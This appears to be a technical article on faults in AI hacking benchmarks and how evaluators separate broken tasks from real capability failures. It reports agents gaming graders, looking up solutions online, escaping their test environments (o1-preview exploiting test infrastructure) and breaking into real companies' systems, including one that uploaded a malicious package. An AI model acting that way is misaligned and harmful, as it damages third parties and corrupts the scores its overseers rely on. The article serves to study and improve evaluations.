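The best measurement of how much a parser can lower scores comes from Turtayev and colleagues in 2024, whose agent used a feature of OpenAI's models that forces each reply into fixed fields. When they went back to InterCode's original command parsing, the agent solved 73 of 85 tasks instead of 81. Of the seven changes they tried, only switching to the weaker model GPT-4o-mini lowered the score more. Chance may explain part of the drop, but the agent had five attempts at each task, so occasional formatting errors should have had little effect.

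A model can also fail to work with a scaffold at all. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model trained for software engineering, solved no tasks in any of the three benchmarks in *Cyber-Zero*. Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family, solved 34.1% of InterCode-CTF. Manual inspection showed that the specialised model failed to follow basic instructions. After training on 9,464 synthetic hacking logs in the scaffold's format, the specialised model solved 46.2% and the general model 47.3%. The training taught hacking as well as format, so the improvement can't be attributed to format alone. Still, some InterCode-CTF tasks only require searching a file for a string, so a score of zero on them is weak evidence that a model lacks hacking knowledge.

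### When output fills the context window

In the simplest scaffolds, every request to the model contains the whole history of the run, so a single command with a very long output can fill the context window. For example, a decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, and its output for a large program may be 500,000 characters long. At about four characters per token, that is 125,000 tokens, which nearly fills a 128,000-token window. With the rest of the history included, the next request doesn't fit, and a scaffold that can't shorten the history has to end the run.

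The easiest remedy is to truncate each output. Turtayev and colleagues started with a limit of 500 characters, perhaps ten lines of code. They later raised it to 3,500 but kept a limit because about 10% of outputs exceeded the context window. A scaffold that keeps only the beginning of an output can remove the most useful part, because a long Python error message names the error in its last line.

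Other scaffolds, such as Cybench's, drop old rounds. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* calls the result context forgetting. An agent that loses a password this way must find it again before it can log in.

A summary keeps more of the history in less space. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had their agents summarise earlier findings when the history grew too long. But hacking often depends on exact strings, and a summary that gets one digit of a memory address wrong is useless for an exploit. If a separate, stronger model writes the summaries, the score partly reflects that model's ability.

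Paging loses no text but uses up turns. The file viewer in *Cyber-Zero* shows 100 lines at a time, so reading a 3,000-line decompilation from start to finish takes 30 of the 40 turns allowed. Searching is much faster if the agent knows what to look for. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) found that its agent failed mainly by running out of attempts, and suggested that receiving output in small pieces was one reason. The instructions printed by the *Cyber-Zero* viewer also contain a mistake: they say that scroll_up, like scroll_down, moves the window down. The agent can probably still tell the right direction from the command names.

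### From EnIGMA to EnIGMA+

EnIGMA, one of the two agents in the CTFusion experiments, could use a language model to summarise long outputs, but that model first had to read the whole output. *Cyber-Zero* observed that decompiled code could exceed the context window of some models, so the summariser could run out of context on the outputs it was meant to shorten. This would also distort comparisons between models by penalising those with small windows.

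The modified scaffold, EnIGMA+, therefore uses EnIGMA's "Simple Summarizer", which works without a model. It saves long outputs to a file that the agent pages through.

EnIGMA+ also gives each container its own network interface so that tasks can run at the same time without interfering. This cut the time for more than 300 tasks to under five hours, from one to three days. In NYU CTF Bench, server names such as rev.chal.csaw.io seem to refer to a category rather than to one task. If two servers with the same name shared a Docker network, an agent could attack the wrong one.

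A third change replaced EnIGMA's limit of $3 per task with a limit of 40 turns, to make comparisons fairer between models with different prices. It also means that a long output uses no more of the limit than a short one. Under the old limit, one big decompilation could have used most of the budget. At $3 per million input tokens, a 20,000-token listing that stays in the history adds 6 cents to every later turn, or $2.40 over 40 turns. Because the three changes were made together, a difference between EnIGMA and EnIGMA+ scores can't be attributed to any one of them.

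### Sorting failed runs by rule

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* gives the most detailed counts of both faults. Wei and colleagues wrote rules to sort failed runs automatically and applied them to runs of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on 40 Cybench tasks, 200 NYU CTF Bench tasks and 36 InterCode-CTF tasks (the test portion of the 90 they had kept). Runs were limited to 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and each cell gives the results for those limits in order. The counts aren't whole numbers because they are averages over repeated runs.

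| Category | Rule | Cybench | NYU CTF Bench | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window exceeded | History passes 128,000 tokens | 2.0 / 2.4 / 5.9 | 13.4 / 8.3 / 31.5 | 3.7 / 3.7 / 4.9 |
| Format mismatch | Scaffold can't parse the model's output | 5.8 / 11.2 / 14.7 | 14.3 / 40.7 / 60.5 | 0.6 / 2.9 / 3.7 |
| Tunnel vision | Agent repeats the same response until the limit | 3.6 / 4.8 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 33.2 / 21.5 | 1.2 / 0.9 / 1.0 |
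| Wrong flag | Agent submits wrong flags until the limit | 1.1 / 0.9 / 0.8 | 1.9 / 4.2 / 2.9 | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.0 |
| Maximum rounds exceeded | Run reaches the limit for another reason | 25.5 / 17.8 / 12.6 | 131.2 / 107.0 / 72.5 | 11.8 / 7.3 / 4.5 |
| Other | Any other problem | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 4.3 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| All failed tasks | | 38.0 / 37.4 / 37.5 | 194.9 / 193.5 / 193.2 | 18.7 / 16.2 / 15.1 |

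The rules for format mismatch and tunnel vision use the last five rounds before the limit, so a run that had format trouble early and recovered counts under another heading.

Extra rounds helped little on the two harder benchmarks. When the limit on Cybench rose from 10 to 30 rounds, the number of failed tasks fell by only half a task. Failures in the "maximum rounds" category fell by 12.9, but format mismatches and context overflows together rose by 12.8. At 30 rounds, these two categories made up about half of all failures on each benchmark. Wei and colleagues suggest that long histories overwhelm the model and make it stray from the format. A longer run also has more chances to get stuck in a format error.

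In the table, context overflows on NYU CTF Bench fell from 13.4 to 8.3 when the limit rose from 10 rounds to 20. This looks wrong, because a run that overflows within 10 rounds would also overflow with a limit of 20. The drop is too large to attribute easily to chance. Some other condition may have differed between the two settings, so small differences elsewhere in the table also deserve some caution.

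### Faults and capability failures in the table

Like a hung command, context overflow is mostly a fault of the scaffold. The agent chose a command that produced too much output, but the scaffold could have truncated the output instead of ending the run.

The format mismatch category mixes replies that contained a sound command with replies that didn't, because the rules don't check for one. Some mismatches may result from the evaluators' settings. Wei and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so a reply with a long exploit script could be cut off before the tool call was complete. No parser could read that call, even if the model knew the format well.

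Their experiments with the scaffold suggest that many mismatches were avoidable. They had the same model rewrite the part of the scaffold that handles each round, and the rewritten version could request several replies and choose one. On InterCode-CTF, format mismatches fell from 2.9 to zero, and failed tasks from 16.2 to 13.2 after two rewrites. Failures from reaching the round limit rose from 7.3 to 9.4, so some agents probably got past the format problem but then ran out of rounds.

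The evidence that better prompts help is weaker. Wei and colleagues credit prompt refinement with cutting mismatches from 2.9 to 0.2 over ten attempts. But mismatches also fell from 2.4 to 0.1 over ten attempts with an unchanged prompt, so retrying may account for the whole improvement.

Tunnel vision is usually a capability failure. *Cyber-Zero* measured a similar behavior, the share of runs in which an agent repeats an action three times in a row. With the same scaffold, the rate was 46.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 17.4% for the 32-billion version. Training on hacking logs reduced these rates to 19.2% and 7.4%. The rate would not vary this much between models if the scaffold were the main cause.

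Tunnel vision overlaps with format mismatch. In the failed run on InterCode-CTF's Challenge 62, the agent kept repeating a message that lists memory addresses and, as printed, contains no command. The scaffold's last reply was only an instruction to "proceed to the next step using your best judgment". Telling the agent that no command had arrived might have broken the loop.

A wrong flag is a capability failure unless the answer key or the grader is wrong, as in InterCode-CTF's task 15. Running out of rounds is an ordinary failure under the round limit, but this category probably also includes broken tasks. Wei and colleagues ran all 200 NYU tasks, including the eight that *Cyber-Zero* dropped as unusable. None of their rules detects a server that never started, so the runs on those eight tasks were most likely counted as running out of rounds.

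Giving each run a single label also hides cases with two causes. *UniACE* (2026), a general framework for testing agents, labels parsing failures and context overflow separately from faulty reasoning. It allows several labels per run but has none for a broken task. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had five models judge the logs of network attacks. Each judge chose one main cause and recorded separately whether the surrounding software had contributed. This suits format errors, because the model can break a formatting rule and the scaffold can then turn that mistake into a failed run.

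### Do newer models still fail this way?

The counts from Wei and colleagues come from a small open model that is now far behind the best models, so they are not a reliable guide to how often current agents fail. Newer evidence suggests that both problems are less common now but still affect certain models.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering tasks with the D-CIPHER scaffold. Of 852 failed runs, 50% exhausted their budget, 25% ended when the agent gave up, 19% reached the round limit, 4% ended with tool errors, and 2% were killed or timed out. The first three groups could still include undetected format problems, since Wei and colleagues found those in the older data only after splitting up the runs that reached the limit. But with a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in just 14% of 28 such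 failures and GPT-5 in 10% of 29. Most of these agents had apparently got stuck trying to understand the program.

The average of 4% hides a large effect on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, where errors ended 37% of the failed runs. Its success rate of 51.8% fits 44 successes in 85 runs, so about 15 of its 41 failures were errors. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably better, partly because Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (58.1%) and Haiku 4.5 (52.9%). If six of those 15 runs had succeeded, Opus 4.5 would have scored higher than both. The errors may have been the model's own malformed tool calls, in which case the low score is fair for that agent. If they came from the scaffold or the provider, the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

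Formatting problems can also be concentrated in one model. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), which covers software analysis rather than hacking, attributes 42 failures to output that the scaffold couldn't parse. Most involved DeepSeek-V3.2, which often returned empty replies that used up rounds without any action. Lohrasbi and colleagues excluded GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, from some settings because it couldn't produce the structured output their system required. The newer models they compared, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, used the same interface.

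Context limits still affected strong models in Bouchari and colleagues' web tasks. Their agents with GPT-5 and the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.5 struggled with blind SQL injection, in which the attacker can't see the query results and has to extract the data piece by piece. The attack strings grew until they took up much of the context window, and the agents lost track of what they were doing. This looks more like a capability failure than a fault in the test, because the researchers' own agents could run Python scripts, and a script that sent all the queries and printed only the final result would have used very little context.

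The latest models can evidently work far beyond a single context window. In GPT-6 Astra's long runs in Zero Energy, the scaffold almost certainly had to discard or condense most of the history, but the agent still had what it needed to finish.

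## Faults that raise scores or reach real systems

Hung commands and rejected answers lower agents' scores. Other faults give an agent points for an attack it never carried out, and some have let agents leave the test environment and get into real companies' systems.

CVE-Bench has the best-documented cases of undeserved points, because its developers looked for them. Its 40 tasks use real web applications with critical security flaws. The agent has to cause some damage, such as taking the application offline or logging in as an administrator, rather than submit a flag. The grader checks whether the damage happened, which is harder than checking whether two strings match.

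### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) and uses CVE-Bench as a case study. The checklist is based on two conditions: an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and the grader should report a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

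For the task setup, the checklist asks developers to:

- state the versions of the tools and detect interruptions of outside services
- clear away anything left over from the previous run
- keep the answers out of the agent's reach
- freeze the environment when they release the benchmark
- verify that every task can be solved, preferably with an automatic solver
- investigate odd results in trial runs, since agents that fail easy tasks may be facing impossible ones, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut

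The checklist's requirements for grading depend on the method. A grader that compares text should accept equivalent answers and be hard to pass by guessing. A grader that inspects the state of a system, as in CVE-Bench, should recognise every result that a real success could produce, and should not pass an agent for a trivial change. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including whether developers publish the score of an agent that does nothing useful.

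Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found setup flaws in seven and grading flaws in seven. Some flaws lowered scores and others raised them. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service test, some requests are impossible and the right response is to leave the database alone. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the tasks, and one that crashed before its first action presumably would too.

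Cybench met every requirement for task setup, but individual copies of a benchmark can still have faults. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that somebody had left accessible to them.

### False successes in CVE-Bench

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the repairs they made using the checklist. One error showed up in trial runs, when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at one of the more complex tasks, which was to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agent had contacted the server itself, and the grader didn't check where the request came from.

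| Tasks | What earned credit by mistake | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks with time-based database attacks | A delay command in the database's log, even if the database never ran it | The agent has to extract specific data |
| Three tasks with a forbidden server | Any contact with the server, including the agent's own | The server accepts connections only from the application |
| Two login tasks | A failed login | The grader no longer counts it |
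| One task with an administrator page | Opening the page, which required no password | The page is no longer open to everyone |
| WordPress tasks | Changes that WordPress made while starting up | The grader records the initial state after start-up |

The last row comes from *CyberEvolver*, which used the later version 2.1. The grader compared the application's state with a snapshot, but it could take the snapshot before WordPress had finished setting up its database. WordPress's own changes then counted as a successful attack. The developers had reported fixing a similar timing problem in version 2.0. Either that fix didn't cover these tasks, or *CyberEvolver*'s own software, which runs many tasks in parallel, brought the problem back.

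A reference solution can't reveal that a task awards points without a successful attack, because the reference solution's attack does succeed. The evaluator also needs a run in which the agent does nothing. If that run passes, the task is awarding points that the agent hasn't earned.

CAISI also found that several models passed tasks in its private version of CVE-Bench by causing the required damage without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by overloading it. CAISI counts this as gaming the grader, which is right for a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw. But the outage harms the victim either way, so the same run could be a fair success in a test of whether a model can take a server offline.

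### What the 33% measures

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimation of performance in CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points. This figure evidently comes from the database repair alone, which lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, though other agents may have lost less. The repair to the forbidden server lowered success rates by up to 10%.

The reported falls of 32.5 and 10 points don't fit the list of repaired tasks. Stricter checks on nine of the benchmark's 40 tasks can lower the overall score by at most 22.5 points, and stricter checks on three tasks can lower it by at most 7.5. The reported falls equal 13 and 4 tasks, so perhaps more tasks used the loose checks when the team measured their effect.

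Subtracting 33 points from a published CVE-Bench score would therefore be a mistake. The best result in the original paper was 12.5%, with five attempts and a description of the flaw, so the corrected score would be negative. *CyberEvolver* estimates that the best agent scored about 57.5% before the database repair and 12.5% after it. The second figure equals the original published score, which suggests that the original results may not have contained the error. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' description of the case study as an improvement made during development.

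The version still matters for later scores. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks, using version 1.0, which predates the repairs. Even if all 12 tasks with the two main errors were among those 34 and every one was a false success, the model would still have solved about 55%, so the two errors could account for a large part of the score but not most of it.

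### A flag from a target that never started

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 models, a report on their safety tests, describes a CTF task in which the container with the target failed to start. The model o1-preview investigated the problem, found a flaw in the test infrastructure and used it to obtain the flag.

Counting the run as a pass would be unfair because the task was meant to test whether the model could exploit a particular program, which wasn't running. It would also be unfair to count it as a failure, since no agent could have solved the task as intended. The model did show skill at diagnosing an unfamiliar system, but the task wasn't meant to measure that. The best option is to leave the run out of the score, describe it separately, fix both faults and run the task again.

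The model is long out of date, but the situation keeps recurring. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert, but did no damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests began messaging one another to ask for help with an impossible task.

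When a task is broken, a persistent agent may look for another way to get the flag. If it finds one, an ordinary harness will record a pass, so a broken task can raise scores as well as lower them.

### Solutions from the web

Agents also take shortcuts on tasks that work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The agents had web access, and solutions to many Cybench tasks are online.

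Each model attempted each task once with each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The team analysed 1,495 of the 1,518 runs. It excluded the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 with the standard prompt because the model ended most of them almost immediately.

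A language model checked every log for signs of cheating, and a program searched for suspicious commands and queries. The model then rechecked the cases where their results differed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved.

| Prompt | Passes | Without signs of cheating | With signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 132 | 78 (37.1%) |
| Standard | 204 | 174 | 30 (14.7%) |
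| Severe | 185 | 174 | 11 (5.9%) |

A web search that names the competition counts as cheating even if it finds nothing. An agent that runs such a search without success and then solves the puzzle itself is still counted in the last column, so the 37.1% is not the share of passes that agents would have lost without cheating.

The rest of the table suggests that the models could have solved many of these tasks without cheating. Excluding Grok 4.20, the other 21 models passed 205 times with the baseline prompt and 204 times with the standard one, while their clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Only 8 of Claude Opus 4.8's 19 baseline passes were clean, but all 20 of its passes were clean once the prompt prohibited cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's baseline score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. It had 9 clean passes with the standard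 prompt, so the real inflation was probably far smaller.

Some evidence points the other way. The severe prompt cut the number of passes to 185, and Lee and colleagues saw a 29% relative drop in the pass rate when they told agents in CTFusion not to cheat. The lost passes may have depended on cheating, or the warning may have made models too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8's passes without cheating fell from 20 to 14 under the severe prompt. Chance also plays a part, since the team estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks.

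Earlier audits found much lower rates, largely because they counted different things. The Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues looked for Cybench runs that succeeded by using a published solution or overwriting a test. CAISI found four cases on Cybench in which a model succeeded by using an online solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It also looked at failed attempts, which seemed to be much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right. AISI counts attempts on its own tasks, and The Decoder reports AISI's rates for five models.

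| Audit | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solution found online and used | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Solution found online and used, or test overwritten | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| AISI | Any attempt to go out of scope or break a rule | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Any attempt | All 506 runs | 33.0% |
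| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Any attempt in a run that passed | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |

The prompts also differ. At baseline, nobody had told the Dreadnode agents not to search the web, so "cheating" is a harsh word for what they did. CAISI's term "solution contamination" fits better because it describes a flaw in the result rather than in the agent. Under the severe prompt, the rate was 5.9%, not far from Meerkat's 3.4%.

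Attempted cheating doesn't have to distort a published score. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before publishing results and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in the results. Without such a review, the Dreadnode audit is a good reason to doubt a high Cybench score from an agent with web access, but it doesn't show how much to lower the score.

A stricter prompt is easy to add, but it doesn't stop every way of looking up the answer. When the severe prompt replaced the baseline one, runs with a suspicious web search fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched its own test machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Cutting off the internet is more reliable, as long as somebody checks that the connection is closed.

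### A sealed test with an open connection

In 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, ran CTF tasks with an open internet connection, although the tasks were supposed to be offline and were described that way in the prompts. Irregular admitted that access had been "unintentionally made available", according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January, in logs that the first search had missed.

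In four runs of one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and instead attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In another task, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real. In a third task, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar accident in Irregular's tests, in which a fictional target's name matched a real web address and a model broke into the site.

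Such a run shows almost nothing about how well the agent can do the intended task. If the agent couldn't reach the target, a zero would be meaningless, as it would with any other server that was down. If the open connection helped the agent get the flag, that wouldn't be a fair pass either.

The run shows that the model can break into some real systems without human help. One success is enough to show this, and nobody had simplified those systems for a test. But Anthropic says the models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, so the incidents are not evidence that the models could defeat a well-defended network.

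Break-ins to real systems also don't provide a success rate. An agent with a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting into a randomly chosen system would have about a 95% chance of at least one success if it tried 9,000 of them. A break-in after that many attempts may reflect how common badly protected systems are more than the agent's skill. An evaluator can't check the result by repeating the attack, since that would mean breaking into the same company again.

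Six runs out of 141,006 are too few to change an average score noticeably. But the open connection could have affected other results, because an agent that believes it is offline may discover the connection and look up a solution without attacking anyone. Evaluators who find such a connection therefore need to review the runs that passed normally as well as the break-ins.

How much the test is to blame is disputed, and Anthropic has changed its own view. In July, it considered the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models, but it withdrew that judgement in September after a closer analysis. When separate copies of Mythos 5 read the results of its commands one at a time, they judged 79% to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1%. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased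 towards continuing the task, and that the models had been reckless.

The later view is more convincing, but the setup was still at fault. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened in a properly isolated environment. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. A way to report a broken task and stop would have given that model an alternative, and the evaluators would have learned of the fault months before they found it in the logs.

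## Telling a fault from a lack of ability

A server outage and a failed attack can leave almost the same log, and a solution script can't show why a particular run failed. To find the cause, evaluators read failed runs themselves, search thousands of logs with software, or change one thing and run the agent again.

### Sorting failures by hand

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in 2024 on capability elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any other set of tasks. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A third category, "tradeoffs", covers failures where a fix helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. For example, an agent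 may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

The evaluator needs one set of tasks for practice and another for the final score. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on the practice tasks and identify the main causes of failure.
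3. Fix the spurious failures and make a serious attempt at the others.
4. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and either every major type of failure has a fix or new types keep appearing after the five most important ones are gone.
5. Run the final tasks and read every failed run. For a spurious failure, fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
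6. Leave all other failures in the score.

METR always counts bugs as spurious failures. Its examples include a prompt that describes a tool incorrectly, a missing file, a wrong time limit and a sandbox that is more restrictive than intended. But the category also covers runs in which the agent refuses the task or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Nothing is broken in those runs, so spurious failures can far outnumber faults.

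One of the spurious habits METR lists for agents is assuming that a hard task must contain a mistake or be missing a file. An agent's complaint about its environment, such as GPT-4o's in Cybench's Urgent task, is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

Counting a spurious failure as a success is the most questionable option in step 5. If the target server was down, only a new run can show whether the agent would have broken into it. The option makes more sense when the log already contains the correct flag. METR's guidelines are generous partly because they try to estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement.

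METR's *Resources*, the page that introduces the guidelines, warns that a score may be too low if evaluators mistake fixable failures for real ones, and too high if they treat real failures as spurious. Suppose an agent gets "connection refused". If the server was down but the evaluators blame the agent for trying the wrong port, they understate its ability. If the agent did mistype the port but they blame the server, they will give it an undeserved second attempt. For an agent that solves the task 30% of the time, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 51%.

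METR suggests having a third party check that every failed run has a written explanation. It also suggests looking for very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which may mean that the task or the agent sometimes crashes. If the total score falls noticeably after the evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. These checks focus on failed runs, so they would miss many undeserved passes from a loose grader. METR also says it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that its categories behave as expected.

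When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, it could not fully separate faults from a lack of ability. METR found that the two models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities, partly because many potentially fixable failures remained even after it had worked on the scaffold. The scores were therefore lower bounds, which are poor evidence that a model is not dangerous. Those models are long out of date, but the problem can recur with any new model if evaluators have only a few weeks to learn how it behaves.

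### Checking 6,390 logs

Reviewers can hardly read every failure when there are thousands. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 review covered 6,390 logs, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Its team first read failed runs from ten tasks, then turned what they noticed into checks that software could apply to many more logs.

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very short logs | A lucky guess or a broken grader | No log had fewer than two messages from the model |
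| Share of replies with a tool call | A model that doesn't work properly with the scaffold | Below 75% for three of one developer's older models |
| Number of calls to each tool | A tool that doesn't work, or one the model misuses | Every model could call every tool, but B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts |
| Parsing errors | Commands that the scaffold rejects | Negligible |
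| Reasoning tokens | A setting that has no effect | Two models hardly used any, although the setting was "high" |
| Keywords | Refusals and blocked requests | 31% of the logs of a model called B5 contained a usage-policy warning |

The checks turned up few signs of software bugs. The main problems were refusals and models that stopped trying, and AISI couldn't say how many more tasks the models would have solved otherwise. It's also unclear whether the provider ignored the setting for reasoning tokens, which would be a fault, or the models chose not to reason at length, because either would produce the same number of tokens.

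AISI also used GPT-4.1 to search other models' messages for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". On ten unsolved tasks, three of the nine models made such statements, or asked the user for help, in 20% to 60% of their messages.

One model, A1, wrote a farewell attributing its failure to a "lack of access to the critical program files". The files may have been missing, or A1 may have looked in the wrong folder. GPT-4.1 couldn't have determined which, because it received only the models' commentary and not the output of their commands, where a "no such file" error would appear. To find out, somebody would have to look inside the container or find a run in which another agent opened the files.

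The scan cost about £30 per statement for 90 logs, so applying one statement to all 6,390 logs would have cost roughly £2,100 at most. AISI only spot-checked the results and says a statistical validation would have been better.

A finding from reading logs is most convincing when somebody tests it. Transluce, a research organisation, used its log-reading software Docent on runs of InterCode and noticed that agents kept calling packages that were missing from the container. Installing the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Some of the gain may be luck, since the benchmark has at most 100 tasks. Palisade Research saw a smaller effect when it removed its extra packages.

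### How reliable are automated log readers?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of agents is credible without log analysis. Even a well-built benchmark needs it, they say, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Faults are an even stronger reason to analyze logs, because some appear only during the run. A container can work when the evaluators check the task and then run out of memory in the fifth hour, and only a record of the run can reveal the crash.

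Another objection is that the log reader is also a language model and may be as unreliable as the agent. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They recommend checking the reader's labels against human ones, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the reader's instructions. They also recommend comparing how often a label appears in failed and successful runs. If "server error" is equally common in both, it probably isn't what makes runs fail.

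They tested how reliable two readers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were on the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer service, not hacking. Each reader was given a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues judged by hand that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed, and the table uses their judgement as the standard. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and the task-by-task results.

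| Reader | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Flawed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Tasks flagged by both models | 29 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Reviewers at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The two models caught 92% and 96% of the flawed tasks, but only 66% and 73% of the tasks they flagged were flawed. Requiring both models to agree helps only a little because they often wrongly flag the same tasks.

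False alarms would be a bigger problem in a benchmark with fewer flaws. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, or 48%. Suppose 6 of 100 hacking tasks are broken, which is close to the share that *Cyber-Zero* reported. At the same error rates, GPT-5 would flag five or six of the broken tasks and about 45 of the sound ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. Checking only the flagged tasks would still halve the number a person has to review, but an evaluator who dropped them all without checking would lose about half the benchmark.

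These error rates may not carry over to hacking. An error such as "command not found" is fairly clear, whereas deciding whether a refund breaks an ambiguous policy takes judgement. But the cause of a refused connection may not be in the agent's log at all. The human standard is also imperfect. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after an automated pass, which may have influenced their judgements, and they disagreed with Amazon's reviewers on 9 of the 50 tasks.

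Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) report a higher figure in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, which tested assistants that work with everyday apps. Two language models read whole runs and agreed with a program's failure flags in at least 95% of the entries compared. The models answered narrower questions, such as whether the agent had repeated a payment without checking if the first one went through. Agreement can also be high simply because failures are rare. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a model that never reports it will agree with the program 95% of the time.

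Very long logs make the work harder still. METR (2026) had about 1,300 extremely long logs when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It had to delegate much of the analysis and warns that the delegated work was often unreliable.

### Checkpoints and exposure

Log readers, human or automated, can only suggest why a run failed. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, tested such an explanation by experiment. (Wei Shao's group is at the University of California, Davis, and is not the team behind NYU CTF Bench.)

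Their main task is meant to test whether an agent can remember something and use it later. The agent explores a small network of services, finds a value generated for that run, completes 2, 8 or 20 intermediate steps, and then needs the value again to get the final result. The evaluator records progress at ten main checkpoints, such as finding a service, seeing the value and finishing the steps. The agent earns a checkpoint only if the evidence appears in something it received, such as the output of a command, so an attempt alone doesn't count.

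The third checkpoint, seeing the exact value, matters most because an agent can't forget a value it never saw. Shao and colleagues call reaching this checkpoint "exposure", and the run can test the agent's memory only from that point on.

In the first round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the task in 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it in all 15. Nine of Flash's ten failures happened before exposure, when it had nothing to remember yet. It solved the task in five of the six runs that did reach exposure, so its low overall score is not good evidence of a poor memory.

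Checkpoints also showed that some of the team's other tasks didn't test what they were supposed to. One was designed to compare how agents retry after two unclear results in a row. In 20 runs, no agent got the second unclear result, because they all switched approaches or stopped before that. Most runs still succeeded, so the pass rate didn't reveal the problem.

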